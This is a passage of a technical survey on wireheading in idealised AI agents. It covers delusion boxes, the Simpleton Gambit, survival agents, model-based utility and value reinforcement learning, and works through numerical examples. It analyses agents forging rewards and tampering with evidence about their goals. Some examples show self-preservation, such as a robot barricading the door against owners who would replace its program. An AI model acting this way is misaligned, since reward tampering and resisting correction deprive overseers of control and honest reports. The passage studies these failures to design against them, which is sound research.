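| Goal-seeking | Observations that achieve the goal at the next step | Whenever it would take longer by itself |
| Prediction-seeking | Observations that it can predict perfectly | Whenever it expects to make errors otherwise |
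| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out more candidate worlds than its own experiments would | Rarely, since a simpleton cannot experiment |

In principle, the knowledge-seeker could also be led to give up control. It would lose nothing by doing so if the environment supplied informative observations whatever the agent did. But such observations are hard to keep supplying, whereas a constant reward of 1 is easy.

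An agent may also be wrong about the offer. According to GreaterWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, an agent that accepts a false offer gets a very low payoff because it can no longer act. If a reward agent expects 0.6 per step from honest work and 0 forever after accepting a false offer, it accepts once it is more than 60% sure that the offer is genuine. An agent that tries a delusion box that doesn't work can return to its task at the next step, but a simpleton cannot.

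Heinisch considered a variant in which the agent's utility function can also change. Take a robot whose utility is the share of rooms that are clean, and which expects 0.6 per step for the next ten steps. The gambit would replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Heinisch compared three designs:

- One judges the future by the utility function it will have at the end. It sees a perfect score and accepts.
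- One adds up the utility it will experience at each step, under whatever function is then in place. It compares 10 with 6 and accepts, unless accepting costs more right now than it gains later.
- One uses its present function throughout but assumes that it will go on acting on that function. It does not foresee that the simpleton will stop cleaning, so the two futures look much the same to it.

A commenter on Heinisch's post proposed an agent that uses its present utility function and predicts what its successor will do. This agent compares 6 with the 0 that an idle simpleton would achieve, and refuses the modification. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt et al. (2016) concluded more generally that the possibility of self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent meets the same two requirements, anticipating the consequences of self-modification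 and evaluating the future with its current utility function.

Ring and Orseau's formula meets both requirements, yet their reward agent still accepts the gambit. The requirements protect the agent's existing utility function, which for this agent is the reward it receives. The agent can therefore increase its utility by changing the reward signal, without changing the function.

### The survival agent and Statement 5

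To study how mortality affects the four agents, Ring and Orseau added a fifth, the survival agent. Its utility is 1 at each step where its code is still the original, $c_t=c_0$, and 0 otherwise. Like the reward agent, it weights the next $m$ steps equally. It has no reason to accept the Simpleton Gambit, because changing its code would by definition reduce its utility to 0.

The delusion box doesn't help this agent either, since it changes $o''$ but not $c$. Ring and Orseau thought it was intuitively clear that the survival agent would avoid the box, because the agent needs accurate information about threats to its code. The exception is an environment that rewrites any agent that does not use the box.

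Ring and Orseau's Statement 5 is that the survival agent will stop exploring in some environments, even though understanding its surroundings better could help it avoid danger. In their example environment, $q_A$, the agent has two ordinary actions. Action 1 is safe. Action 0 deletes the agent's program for one step, after which the environment restores it. The deletion works like a negative reward, and once the agent gives $q_A$ enough weight, it never tries action 0 again.

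Suppose the agent has a horizon of ten steps and considers two possible worlds, $q_A$ and one in which something will permanently delete the agent after five steps unless the agent takes action 0 now.

| Plan | Steps survived in $q_A$ | Steps survived in the other world |
|---|---|---|
| Always take action 1 | 10 | 5 |
| Take action 0 once, then action 1 | 9 | 10 |

The agent should try action 0 only if it gives $q_A$ a probability below 5/6. An agent that is 90% sure of $q_A$ avoids action 0, and if it is wrong, it loses its code after five steps. It acts optimally given its beliefs, but it has stopped collecting the evidence that could correct them. Ring and Orseau use the proof technique that Orseau had used against AIXI in 2010, so this argument has firmer support than most of the others in the paper. It shows only that such environments exist, not how common they are.

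Surviving can also mislead an agent in the opposite direction. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defines death using semimeasures, which are predictions whose probabilities can add up to less than one. The missing probability is the chance that the agent receives no further observation. Under this definition, an agent that survives a real risk of death becomes more confident that its environment is safe. For example, an agent might begin with equal weights on a safe world and a world that kills it with probability 0.1 at each step. After surviving ten steps, it gives the safe world a probability of 0.74, and after thirty, 0.96. This is correct Bayesian reasoning, but the agent's confidence in this example can only rise because it can never observe its own permanent death.

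### Statement 6: the reward agent becomes a survival agent

Ring and Orseau's main result about mortal agents is that a reward agent with a delusion box is equivalent to the survival agent, provided that both are informed agents, which already know their environment. They argue for the equivalence in a special case with two conditions:

- **Only two programs are possible.** The agent's program is either the original or a simpleton, $A_0$. The simpleton always takes the same ordinary action, sets the box to output 0 and names itself as its successor.
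- **The true reward remains visible.** The agent's observation has room for everything the inner environment sends, including the true reward, alongside the reward that the box has altered. The agent can therefore cheat without losing information about the world.

Both agents have the same horizon function, so they choose the same actions if their utilities are always equal. Proving that the utilities are equal requires an implication in each direction.

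An optimal reward agent with its original code programs the box to give a reward of 1. With any lower reward, the agent would get less utility than it could, so it would not be optimal.

*If the reward is 1, the code is intact.* The only possible program besides the original is $A_0$, which sets the box to output 0 and so makes the reward 0.

The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the code is intact, which is also when the survival agent's utility is 1. However, the reward at each step depends on the program from the step before, so the reward agent, unlike the survival agent, is indifferent to a change at the very end of its horizon. This makes little difference over a long horizon.

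Because of this equivalence, we should expect a mortal agent that has already seized its reward to protect its code, whereas an immortal one would have no reason to pay attention to the world. Suppose a cleaning robot plans ten steps ahead, and its owners will replace its program with the simpleton if they become dissatisfied. If it does nothing, they replace it after three steps. If it cleans, there is a 10% chance that they replace it after three steps anyway. If it barricades the door instead, the chance is 5%. It does not have time to do both.

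| Plan | Expected steps with original code | Expected reward with the box | Expected reward without the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Clean the floor | 9.3 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| Barricade the door | 9.65 | 9.65 | 0 |

The robot cleans if it has no delusion box, but with one it barricades the door, as a survival agent would. If cleaning were a more reliable way to keep its owners away than the barricade, the robot with the box would clean, but only for that reason, so its cleaning would not be evidence that it had left its reward alone.

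Hutter had expected the risk of death to deter AIXI from hacking its reward. In Ring and Orseau's setting it does not, because programming the box is a separate part of the action and does not make death more likely, so the agent can cheat and look after itself at the same time. Tyler made a similar point informally in *The Wirehead Problem*. Heroin addicts have short-circuited their pleasure centres but still need money for the drug, which can lead to crime and violence.

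### How far the equivalence extends

Ring and Orseau suggest that reward agents in the real world could behave precisely like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances". Their argument is close to a proof in the special case, but outside it the conclusion depends on each of the conditions.

If a third program were possible, the reward agent might not protect its code at all. For example, the survival agent would resist an upgrade that ran faster and still set the reward to 1, because it changes the code, but the reward agent would not object. The reward agent would even accept the Simpleton Gambit, in which it becomes a simpleton whose box is certain to output 1 forever. It protects its code only as a means to future reward. In a world with many threats, a clever program is probably better at protecting the reward than a simpleton, so the two agents would often still behave alike.

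The scale of the rewards matters too. Ring and Orseau's rewards run from 0 to 1, so the simpleton's 0 is the worst possible outcome. If they ran from −1 to 0, 0 would be the best, and the agent would lose nothing by becoming the simpleton. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* shows more generally that universal agents seek death when rewards are negative and avoid it when rewards are positive. A designer could in principle use this to build an agent that does not resist shutdown, but the paper also warns that a suicidal agent would be a safety risk.

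Statement 6 covers only informed agents. Ring and Orseau consider it reasonable to assume that a learning agent would behave similarly and become identical in the limit, but they do not prove it. Statement 5 gives a reason for caution, because a learner that stops exploring may never find out what threatens its code.

### Agents that must choose between seeing and cheating

The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker generally have to replace their observations to cheat, so they cannot watch for threats while they do it.

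Ring and Orseau expect the goal-seeker's behavior to depend on its goal. It may first look for a safe state in the inner environment, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box for as long as it needs. Or it may pursue the goal without the box, unless that is more dangerous than using it. A robot whose goal is to see a single picture of a finished bridge needs the box for only one step, so it has little reason to secure itself first. If the goal were to see a hundred such pictures in a row, it would have to stay safe for a hundred steps.

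For the prediction-seeker, Ring and Orseau use a different simpleton, whose box passes on the inner environment's output unchanged. An intact agent can feed itself predictable observations forever. If the environment turns it into the simpleton, it receives unfiltered observations and makes many errors. The informed prediction-seeker therefore behaves much like a survival agent. A learner has a harder choice, because looking for danger exposes it to observations that it may fail to predict. Suppose it would become the simpleton after 40 of the next 100 steps if it never looked, but would stay intact for all 100 if it looked at every tenth step. Even if every look caused an error, looking would give it 90 correct predictions, against 40 plus whatever it guessed correctly as a simpleton. Ring and Orseau nevertheless expected that the learner would probably find the box "quite appealing".

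### Statement 7: the knowledge-seeker wants more than survival

Statement 7 is that the knowledge-seeker cannot be reduced to a survival agent. Ring and Orseau argue for it with a simpler relative, a surprise-seeking agent, whose utility is 1 whenever an observation differs from its prediction. They assume that a modified agent receives only a predictable 0. A surprise then implies that the code is intact, but intact code does not imply a surprise, since an intelligent agent can sit in a place where nothing unexpected happens. The equivalence therefore fails in one direction. (The paper attaches these two reasons to the wrong arrows, but the reasons themselves are sound.)

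The survival agent and the knowledge-seeker choose differently when safety and learning conflict. Suppose an agent can stay in a sealed vault, where its code is safe but it learns nothing, or go on an expedition with a 20% risk of losing its code. The survival agent stays. For the knowledge-seeker, suppose that the worlds consistent with its history have a total weight of 1/2, and that a successful expedition would reduce this to 1/16. Its utility is the negative of this weight, so staying gives −0.5. If a failed expedition teaches it nothing, going gives an expected utility of −(0.8 × 1/16 + 0.2 × 1/2) = −0.15, so it goes.

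The knowledge-seeker still has a reason to protect its code, because a simpleton cannot choose informative actions. Ring and Orseau describe it as "somewhat more timorous" under the threat of death and regard its attempts to survive as consistent with its design. An agent with no interest in deluding itself may therefore still try to stop its owners from reprogramming it.

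## Utility defined over a learned model of the world (2011 to 2012)

Hibbard's defence against self-delusion was to compute utility from the agent's model of the world instead of from its observations. Suppose a bridge-building robot programs the delusion box to show a finished bridge. The goal-seeking agent counts its goal as achieved because it evaluates what it observes. The agent Hibbard proposed in 2012 evaluates the bridge it believes to exist, and a picture it produced itself is no evidence of a bridge.

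Hibbard took the idea from his own motives. He cared whether his dogs were happy, and when they were out of sight he judged them happy because he believed they were resting in the kitchen. He based that judgement on a mental model of the dogs built from past observations, and deceiving his own senses would only have made the model worse.

### Inferring the world, then scoring it

The agent first chooses the program that best explains its history:

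$$\lambda(h)=\arg\max_{q}\;P(h\mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

The candidate programs $q$ can be stochastic. $P(h\mid q)$ is the probability that $q$ would produce the observations in $h$, given the agent's actions, and $\rho(q)$ is the initial weight, set by program length as in AIXI. For example, a program that shows 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise gives the observations 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program that simulates a fair coin gives them a probability of 0.125, and the agent chooses it if it is at least one bit shorter.

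The agent then computes utility from the internal states of the chosen program, $q_0=\lambda(h)$:

$$u(h)=\sum_{z}P(z\mid h,q_0)\,u_{q_0}(h,z)$$

Here $z$ is a possible history of those internal states, and $u_{q_0}(h,z)$ is the score the designer gives it. Because the true $z$ is unknown, the agent averages the scores, weighting each by the probability of its $z$. It then uses the result in the same planning formula as Ring and Orseau's agents.

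Suppose a cleaning robot's utility is 1 if the floor is clean and 0 if it is dirty, and the robot starts out 30% sure that the floor is clean. Its camera shows a clean floor 95% of the time when the floor is clean and 5% of the time when it is dirty. If the robot sees a clean floor, Bayes' rule raises the probability to 0.285/(0.285 + 0.035), or 0.89, so its expected utility is also 0.89. If the robot has taped a photograph of a clean floor over the lens, it sees a clean floor whether or not the floor is clean, so the probability and the expected utility both stay at 0.30.

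The observation is the same in both cases, and only the robot's action differs. The goal-seeker's utility depends on observations alone, so it cannot distinguish them. Hibbard's utility also depends on actions, because the agent learns its model from what it did and what it saw. He points out that an agent whose utility ignored its actions could not account for having blocked its own view.

### Where the incentive disappears

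Hibbard worked through two small environments. In one, the environment randomly redraws a hidden true-or-false value every four steps. The agent observes this value unless it switches on a delusion box, which shows whatever the agent chooses. The agent scores 1 whenever its previous action matches the current value.

An agent that watches can be right on three steps out of four and has to guess on the fourth, so it averages 0.875. An agent that keeps the box on never learns the value and averages 0.5. If the action had to match the observation instead of the value behind it, the agent could set the box to display its own previous action and score 1 at every step.

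| What the action must match | Average score without the box | Average score with the box |
|---|---|---|
| The observation | 0.875 | 1 |
| The value in the modelled environment | 0.875 | 0.5 |

The agent has to learn to distinguish the value from the observation. Hibbard gives it a training period in which a temporary utility function makes it explore. When it switches the delusion box on for a step or two and then off again, the old value reappears, so something other than the observation must have stored it.

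Hibbard's other environment has three true-or-false variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$. The agent observes $s$ and $v$ but not $r$, and scores 1 for naming $r$ correctly. At each step $r$ takes the previous value of $s$, and $v$ takes the previous value of $r$. The new $s$ is true if exactly one of the previous $r$ and $v$ was true, except that with probability 0.01 it takes the opposite value.

An agent that observes the environment directly always knows $r$, because it saw the same value in $s$ one step earlier. An agent using the delusion box has to extrapolate, and every unseen flip of $s$ spoils its later predictions. In this environment, it predicts $r$ correctly about 72% of the time after 70 steps in the box, and 57% after 175. Hibbard proves that an agent with this model and utility function will not use the box.

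The proof assumes that the agent has learned the right model, which Hibbard argued for but did not prove. He wrote a program to try 1,458 possible sets of rules, and only the true set reproduced the agent's observations. But if the random flips happened to coincide with one of the agent's actions, the agent could wrongly conclude that the action caused them. He considered this very unlikely after long training. He also acknowledged that two examples do not prove anything about a broad class of agents.

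His general explanation is that these agents must keep observing because they need sharper probabilities to get more utility. This is true of his examples, where the agent gets utility from knowing something, but the cleaning robot gets utility from a clean floor, whether or not it knows the floor is clean. Before it looks, its expected utility is 0.30. After it looks, its utility will be either 0.89 or 0.02, which averages 0.30. Looking is useful only because a robot that can see the dirt cleans better. The more general reason not to use the box is that the agent gains nothing by faking an observation.

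Hibbard notes an exception in deterministic environments, where an agent that has learned the rules can predict everything and no longer benefits from observing. It might then leave the delusion box on, but this would be harmless because its utility would still depend on doing the task.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, gave a simple general version of the argument. They split the state of the world into an inner state $\check s$, such as the position on a chessboard, and the delusion $d$, which is whatever the agent has done to its sensors. If the utility function depends only on $\check s$, the value of an action is

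$$V_u(a)=\sum_{\check s}B(\check s\mid a)\,u(\check s)$$

where $B(\check s\mid a)$ is the probability the agent gives to $\check s$ after action $a$. The delusion no longer appears, so the agent has no incentive to choose one. The proof takes three lines, because the condition on the utility function does nearly all the work. Hibbard told Everitt and Hutter that his own functions were different in spirit, though they thought that a similar argument applied to both.

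An agent might also rewrite its utility function into one that a delusion could satisfy. Hibbard proves that it will not, provided that it modifies itself only when the change is a strict improvement and that the environment cannot read or write its program. The agent judges every rewrite by its present utility function, and by that standard the change is not an improvement. The proof does not cover Ring and Orseau's mortal agents, because their environment can read and write their programs.

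### Dewey's value learner

*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* cites Hibbard and Daniel Dewey for the idea of a utility function that assigns value to states of affairs. But Hibbard requires the designer to write the utility function, whereas Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, wanted an agent that could learn it.

Dewey criticised reward maximisers for treating their designers' goal only as a means to reward. He therefore expected them to alter their environments to get reward, whether or not this achieved what their designers wanted.

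His alternative, the value learner, has a probability for each of many possible utility functions. In the notation used for AIXI, the value of an action is

$$Q(h,a)=\sum_{h'}P(h'\mid h,a)\sum_{u}P(u\mid h')\,u(h')$$

Here $h'$ is a complete future history, and $P(u\mid h')$ is the probability that $u$ is the right utility function given everything that happens in $h'$. A reward is just another observation and matters only as evidence about $u$. If the robot short-circuits its reward wire, $h'$ includes that event, so under a good rule for $P(u\mid h')$ the rewards that follow would be uninformative.

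The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* uses the example of a drone that can deliver a sandwich to its customer's home or workplace. The drone considers it equally likely that the customer wants either, and a correct delivery has a utility of 1. If it picks one at random, its expected utility is 0.5. If it can check the customer's calendar first, it will know where to go either way, and its expected utility is 1. The agent therefore has a reason to learn what people want, even without a separate instruction to do so.

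However, the drone may have a reason to tamper with the evidence. Suppose the home is farther away, so that a delivery there is worth only 0.5 even if the customer wants it. Checking the calendar honestly is then worth 0.75 on average. If the designer's rule treats any calendar entry as correct, the drone can change the entry to "workplace" and expect 1. The sandwich actually arrives at the workplace, but the drone has changed which utility function it will believe in.

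False observations cannot satisfy a utility function over modelled states, but they can still lead a value learner to adopt one that is easier to satisfy. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) established when some types of agent face this problem and designed an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. Everitt and Hutter tried to remove the incentive to adopt an easier utility function with value reinforcement learning, which treats reward as evidence about an unknown utility function.

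### What the designer must know in advance

In Hibbard's approach, the designer must write a utility function over a model that the agent has not yet learned. This is easy when the designer knows the environment completely, as in chess, but Hibbard considers it impossible when the designer knows nothing about the environment. He places the physical world between these extremes because it is too complex to program in advance, but people know some of the things it contains.

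Hibbard's solution is to write descriptions that the agent later matches to parts of its model. For example, the utility could be 1 when John Smith is healthy, and the agent could use a name, an address and photographs to recognise him. If nothing in the model matches, the agent fails or keeps looking. Hibbard leaves the matching to other research. Everitt and Hutter judged that matching might be very hard when designers cannot read the agent's internal representation, as with a neural network, or when the goal is vague, such as making people happy.

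Some descriptions also distinguish states that no experiment could tell apart. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, another forum post, describes a model with two states that have different rewards but look the same to the agent whatever it does. An agent could then pursue something that exists only as a label in its model. The post's remedy is to define states by their observable consequences. The designer can then base rewards only on differences that the agent could in principle detect, but this does not make the agent care about the observations themselves.

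The model must also be accurate. In his 2013 note, Hibbard replied that inaccurate models cause simpler failures than wireheading. His example was someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and may shoot himself trying to dry his hair. This is a fair reply to the general worry, but a model can be good enough for everyday work and still be wrong about the sensors. If the cleaning robot's model attributes every clean image to a clean floor, it will predict that taping a photograph of a clean floor over the lens is a very fast way to clean. The robot could discover the mistake by removing the photograph, as Hibbard's agents do by switching off the box, but only if it experiments.

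Even with an accurate model, an agent whose goal is human satisfaction might change people instead of satisfying them. In the 2015 book, Hibbard calls a related problem "corrupting the reward generator". To solve it, he proposes a utility function that judges the world at one time by the values people hold at another. The agent would then gain nothing by changing people's values tomorrow if it were still judged by the values they hold today.

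### Utility functions that reward the delusion itself

A utility function can depend on the modelled state of the world and still endorse wireheading. An accurate model includes the agent's sensors and whatever the agent has done to them, so the designer can give utility to tampered sensors, intentionally or not. Everitt and Hutter's example is

$$u^{\mathrm{RL}}(s)=d_s\bigl(u'(s)\bigr)$$

where $u'(s)$ is the reward as first given and $d_s$ is the change that the agent's tampering makes to it. If $d_s$ turns every reward into 1, the utility is 1, whatever the rest of the world is like. The agent has no false beliefs. It knows that it has tampered with the reward, and its utility function values the result. A designer could make this mistake by defining the goal as "the cleanliness monitor reads 100%", since the monitor is also part of the world.

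Value learners cannot easily rule out such functions from experience. The true utility function and its delusion-endorsing version predict the same rewards as long as nobody tampers with them, so untampered evidence eliminates the other candidates but leaves the ratio between these two unchanged. If the true function starts with a probability of 0.01 and the delusion-endorsing version with 0.001, that version's probability rises to about 0.09 once the other candidates are eliminated. Everitt and Hutter suggest that delusion-endorsing functions may start with so little weight that they never give the agent enough reason to wirehead.

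Everitt and Hutter also consider utility functions that depend only slightly on the delusion. If tampering alone can change the utility by at most $\epsilon$, a small loss of utility elsewhere is enough to deter the agent. To construct such functions, they represent the state as a long string of bits, apply the same scoring rule to every short stretch of it, and add up the scores. Suppose the string has a million bits, each stretch has 10, and the sensors occupy 20 adjacent bits. Tampering with the sensors alone then affects only 29 of the nearly one million stretches. This assumes that the string is laid out like the real world and that people care about every part of the world about equally. They leave open whether these assumptions are plausible.

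### Tampering with beliefs

An agent rewarded according to its beliefs about the world may try to change those beliefs. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, consider a cleaning robot that receives more reward the more order it believes there is. Closing its eyes does not increase its reward, because a robot that updates its beliefs properly does not conclude that the dirt is gone when it can't see it. But if the robot can inspect and edit its own memory, it could insert whatever belief earns the highest reward, or replace the routine that updates its beliefs with one that always returns that belief.

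Majha and colleagues were unsure whether an agent that updates exactly by Bayes' rule would have any incentive to tamper with its beliefs. They simulated tampering with rewards and observations but not with beliefs, so they support this part of their case only by argument.

Whether the argument applies to Hibbard's agent depends on whose beliefs count when it plans. Suppose a robot has ten steps left. It expects 80% of the floor to be clean on average if it works, and 20% if it edits its beliefs and stops working.

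| What the agent maximises | Working | Editing its beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| The score its future beliefs will produce | 8 | 10 |
| The cleanliness that its present model predicts | 8 | 2 |

An agent that maximises future scores edits its beliefs to raise them. An agent that judges the future by its present model of the world has no reason to do this. If it wants a clean floor, it predicts that the edit would leave the floor dirty and give it a false memory of a clean one. Hibbard reasoned about his own motives in the same way. He wrote that he avoids methamphetamine because his model of the world predicts that addiction would stop him valuing his health and relationships, which he values now.

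Hibbard's formula does not show that a physical agent would avoid wireheading. It computes utility from the agent's actual history, and in his setting the agent cannot alter its record of that history. A physical agent has to store the record somewhere. If it learns to maximise a score signal computed from the stored record, it is an ordinary reward maximiser whose reward channel includes its own memory.

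### AIXI with general utility functions

The 2011 and 2012 proposals assumed that an agent like AIXI could maximise something other than reward, but nobody had rigorously worked out which utility functions allow this. In a 2012 forum post, *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, Alex Mennen looked for a version of AIXI that would not hack its input channel. He noted that Heinisch had already specified a variant that assigns utility to the whole sequence of actions and observations.

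Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gave a rigorous general definition. They let the utility function be any continuous function of the history, which roughly means that events in the distant future can change the utility only slightly. They show that an optimal policy then exists, whereas without continuity there may be none. For example, suppose an agent can collect a single reward of $1-1/t$ by acting at step $t$, with no discount for delay. Waiting one more step always increases the reward, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

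They also had to decide how to value histories that end. The usual interpretation, as in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, is that the agent has died. Wyeth and Hutter propose an alternative, in which the agent knows nothing about what would come next and assumes the worst.

The two interpretations can lead to different choices. In one of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1, and a risky action gives 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the history before the reward arrives. Each step's reward counts half as much as the previous step's. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1. If an ending means death, always choosing the risky action is worth 2/3, so the agent chooses the safe one. If an ending means ignorance, the worst case the agent considers is a reward of 1 at every later step, because the environment offers only 1 and 2. Always choosing the risky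 action is then worth 4/3, so the agent prefers it.

Wyeth and Hutter do not discuss self-delusion, and their result does not prevent it. They define utility over histories. Their continuous utility functions include the goal-seeker's, which a false picture of a bridge satisfies, and a discounted sum of scores like Hibbard's, which such a picture does not satisfy. The theorem guarantees that each agent has an optimal policy. If Ring and Orseau are right, the goal-seeker's optimal policy can include using the delusion box.

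## Value reinforcement learning and its toy tests (2016)

A value learner has a reason to tamper with its evidence whenever a different utility function would be easier to satisfy. The sandwich drone did this when it changed its customer's calendar. Value reinforcement learning (VRL), which Everitt and Hutter proposed in 2016, is meant to remove this reason while keeping the convenience of training with an ordinary reward signal. The agent treats each reward as evidence about an unknown utility function, and it may take only actions that pass a test on its own beliefs. Everitt and Hutter proved that an agent restricted in this way has no incentive to wirehead when it takes one action and receives one reward. They also tested the idea in a small program.

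### One action, one reward

The running example is an agent that plays chess in front of a judge. The judge follows the true utility function $u^*$, which gives each state of the world a number: 1 if the agent has won, −1 if it has lost and 0 otherwise. The agent does not know this function. The interaction has four steps:

1. The agent takes an action $a$.
2. The world enters a state $s$, which includes both the chessboard and the agent's sensors.
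3. The judge looks at the state and gives the inner reward $\check r=u^*(s)$.
4. The agent receives the observed reward $r=d_s(\check r)$.

The self-delusion function $d_s$ maps the inner reward to the reward the agent's sensors report in state $s$. It returns the inner reward unchanged if the agent has left its sensors alone, and returns 1 for every inner reward if the agent has rewired them to report a win. It corresponds to the program in Ring and Orseau's delusion box, except that it changes only the reward, not the rest of the observation.

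### Two sets of beliefs

The agent has two probability distributions, and the whole method depends on comparing them.

The agent predicts what will happen using the distribution $B$, where $B(s\mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s$ and $B(r\mid s)$ is the probability of observing reward $r$ in that state. A reward agent needs only $B$ to choose its actions, and it wireheads when it predicts that a state with rewired sensors will give it the maximum reward.

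The distribution $C$ describes what the agent believes about the true utility function. $C(u)$ is the probability that the candidate function $u$ is the true one. It implies a prediction about reward, which is the total probability of the candidates that give state $s$ the value $r$:

$$C(r\mid s)=\sum_{u:\,u(s)=r}C(u)$$

After observing a reward, the agent updates $C$ by Bayes' rule. It discards every candidate that gives the state a different value from the reward, and rescales the rest:

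$$C(u\mid s,r)=\frac{C(u)}{C(r\mid s)}\ \text{ if } u(s)=r,\quad\text{otherwise } 0$$

This update takes the observed reward at face value. It ought to use the inner reward, but the agent never sees that.

Suppose the chess agent doesn't know which positions are good, so $C$ gives each of the three rewards a probability of 1/3 in some position. If its sensors work, $B$ should give the same probabilities, since the agent can't be more certain about the judge's rewards than about the judge's utility function. If it has rewired its sensors to report a reward of 1, $B$ gives that reward a probability of 1, while $C$ still gives it 1/3. This difference reveals the tampering without anyone having to list the ways an agent might tamper.

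This works only if the two distributions agree when nobody has tampered, so Everitt and Hutter assume that $B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)$ for every reward $r$ in every state whose sensors report the inner reward unchanged. They call this the consistency assumption.

### Learning from reward does not remove the incentive

The simplest VRL agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, judging each state by the beliefs it will have after it sees the reward:

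$$V(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\sum_{r}B(r\mid s)\,\bar u(s,r),\qquad \bar u(s,r)=\sum_{u}u(s)\,C(u\mid s,r)$$

Here $\bar u(s,r)$ is the average value that the candidates give to state $s$, weighted by the agent's beliefs after it sees reward $r$.

This unconstrained agent (U-VRL) turns out to be a reward agent in disguise. After it observes reward $r$ in state $s$, the only candidates left are those that give $s$ the value $r$. Their average value for $s$ is therefore also $r$, so $\bar u(s,r)=r$ and

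$$V(a)=\sum_{s,r}B(s\mid a)\,B(r\mid s)\,r$$

This is the expected reward, so an agent that believes whatever its reward implies about utility has as much incentive to forge the reward as an agent that maximizes reward directly.

The exception is when no candidate gives $s$ the value $r$, because then $C(r\mid s)=0$ and Bayes' rule divides by zero. This case matters in the chess example, where the agent chooses between a neutral position and a lost one. The agent can also make its sensors change the reward in any way. It considers two candidate utility functions.

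| Candidate | Belief | Value of the neutral position | Value of the lost position |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_1$, the true function | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| $u_2$ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The function $u_2$ would suit someone who wants the agent to lose, such as a parent who has set up the program to play a small child. The designers here want the agent to avoid losing, and the agent correctly believes that this is the more likely goal.

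If the agent loses on purpose and forges a reward of 1, only $u_2$ can explain what it sees. Bayes' rule gives

$$C(u_2\mid \text{lost},1)=\frac{1/3\times1}{2/3\times0+1/3\times1}=1$$

If the agent loses and forges a win, it becomes certain that losing is good, so the value of this plan is 1. The neutral position has value 0 whatever the sensors do, because both candidate utility functions value it at 0. The agent therefore chooses to lose and forge a win. Everitt and Hutter call this indirect wireheading, in which the agent shifts its evidence towards a utility function that is easier to satisfy.

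In this example, the unconstrained agent does worse than an ordinary reward agent. A reward agent can forge a 1 in the neutral position as easily as in the lost one, so it has no reason to lose. The unconstrained agent has to lose, because neither candidate function assigns the neutral position a value of 1. Without this exception to the equivalence, the formula would value the neutral position with a forged reward at 1. If the candidates included a function that values every state at 1, the unconstrained agent could forge its reward in any position.

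### The consistency-preserving constraint

Everitt and Hutter call an action consistency-preserving (CP) if, for every reward $r$,

$$B(s\mid a)>0\;\Rightarrow\;B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)$$

An action is CP if, in every state it might lead to, the agent expects the same rewards as its beliefs about the true utility function predict. The proposed agent, CP-VRL, chooses the CP action with the highest $V(a)$.

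The proof that it has no incentive to wirehead is short. Take any CP action and any state it might lead to. The belief that the agent expects to have in a candidate $u$ after seeing the reward is

$$\sum_r B(r\mid s)\,C(u\mid s,r)=\sum_r C(r\mid s)\,\frac{C(u)\,C(r\mid s,u)}{C(r\mid s)}=C(u)\sum_r C(r\mid s,u)=C(u)$$

Here $C(r\mid s,u)$ is 1 if $u(s)=r$ and 0 otherwise, so the last sum is 1. The constraint allows the replacement of $B(r\mid s)$ by $C(r\mid s)$, which then cancels. Putting the result into the formula for $V(a)$ gives

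$$V(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\sum_{u}C(u)\,u(s)$$

The agent scores each state by the average of its candidate utility functions, weighted by its current beliefs. The observed reward no longer appears in this score, so the agent gains nothing by changing the reward it will see.

The middle step in this proof means that an agent taking a CP action does not expect its beliefs about utility to move in any particular direction, although the reward may well change them. Everitt and Hutter took this idea from a principle that Armstrong had called the conservation of expected ethics. For example, if the drone checks the calendar without changing it, it is equally likely to become certain of "home" or of "workplace", so its average belief in each stays at one half. If it first changes the entry to "workplace", it knows in advance what it will come to believe. Armstrong was concerned with subtler ways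 of doing the same thing, such as asking a person a question in a way that the agent expects to change the answer.

Because $V(a)$ is the expected reward for any action, an ordinary reward agent restricted to the same permitted actions would choose the same one as CP-VRL. In the one-shot model, only the constraint prevents wireheading, and the beliefs about utility matter because they define the constraint. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that VRL is useful only insofar as it allows them to define the constrained agent.

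The theorem covers tampering with evidence, but not candidate utility functions that assign value to tampered sensors for their own sake, like the reward-maximising function $u^{\mathrm{RL}}$. To rule out such functions, every candidate must also depend only on the inner state.

### The chess example under the constraint

The constrained agent values the neutral position at 0 and the lost position at 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so it avoids losing, as its designers want. It cannot lose and then forge a win, because $B$ gives that reward probability 1 and $C$ gives it only 1/3.

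Everitt and Hutter add that some kinds of tampering are also CP in this example, such as making the sensor always report 0, or making it swap 1 and −1 while leaving 0 alone. They explain that these changes preserve the relative likelihood of evidence for the two candidates. This can be checked against the definition by applying each change to the rewards that $C$ predicts.

| Position and sensors | $B$: chance of observing −1, 0, 1 | $C$: chance of −1, 0, 1 | CP? | Value if the agent could choose it |
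|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, intact | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | Yes | 0 |
| Neutral, always 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | Yes | 0 |
| Neutral, swapped | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | Yes | 0 |
| Lost, intact | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | Yes | −1/3 |
| Lost, always 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | No | Undefined |
| Lost, swapped | 1/3, 0, 2/3 | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | No | 1/3 |
| Lost, always 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | No | 1 |

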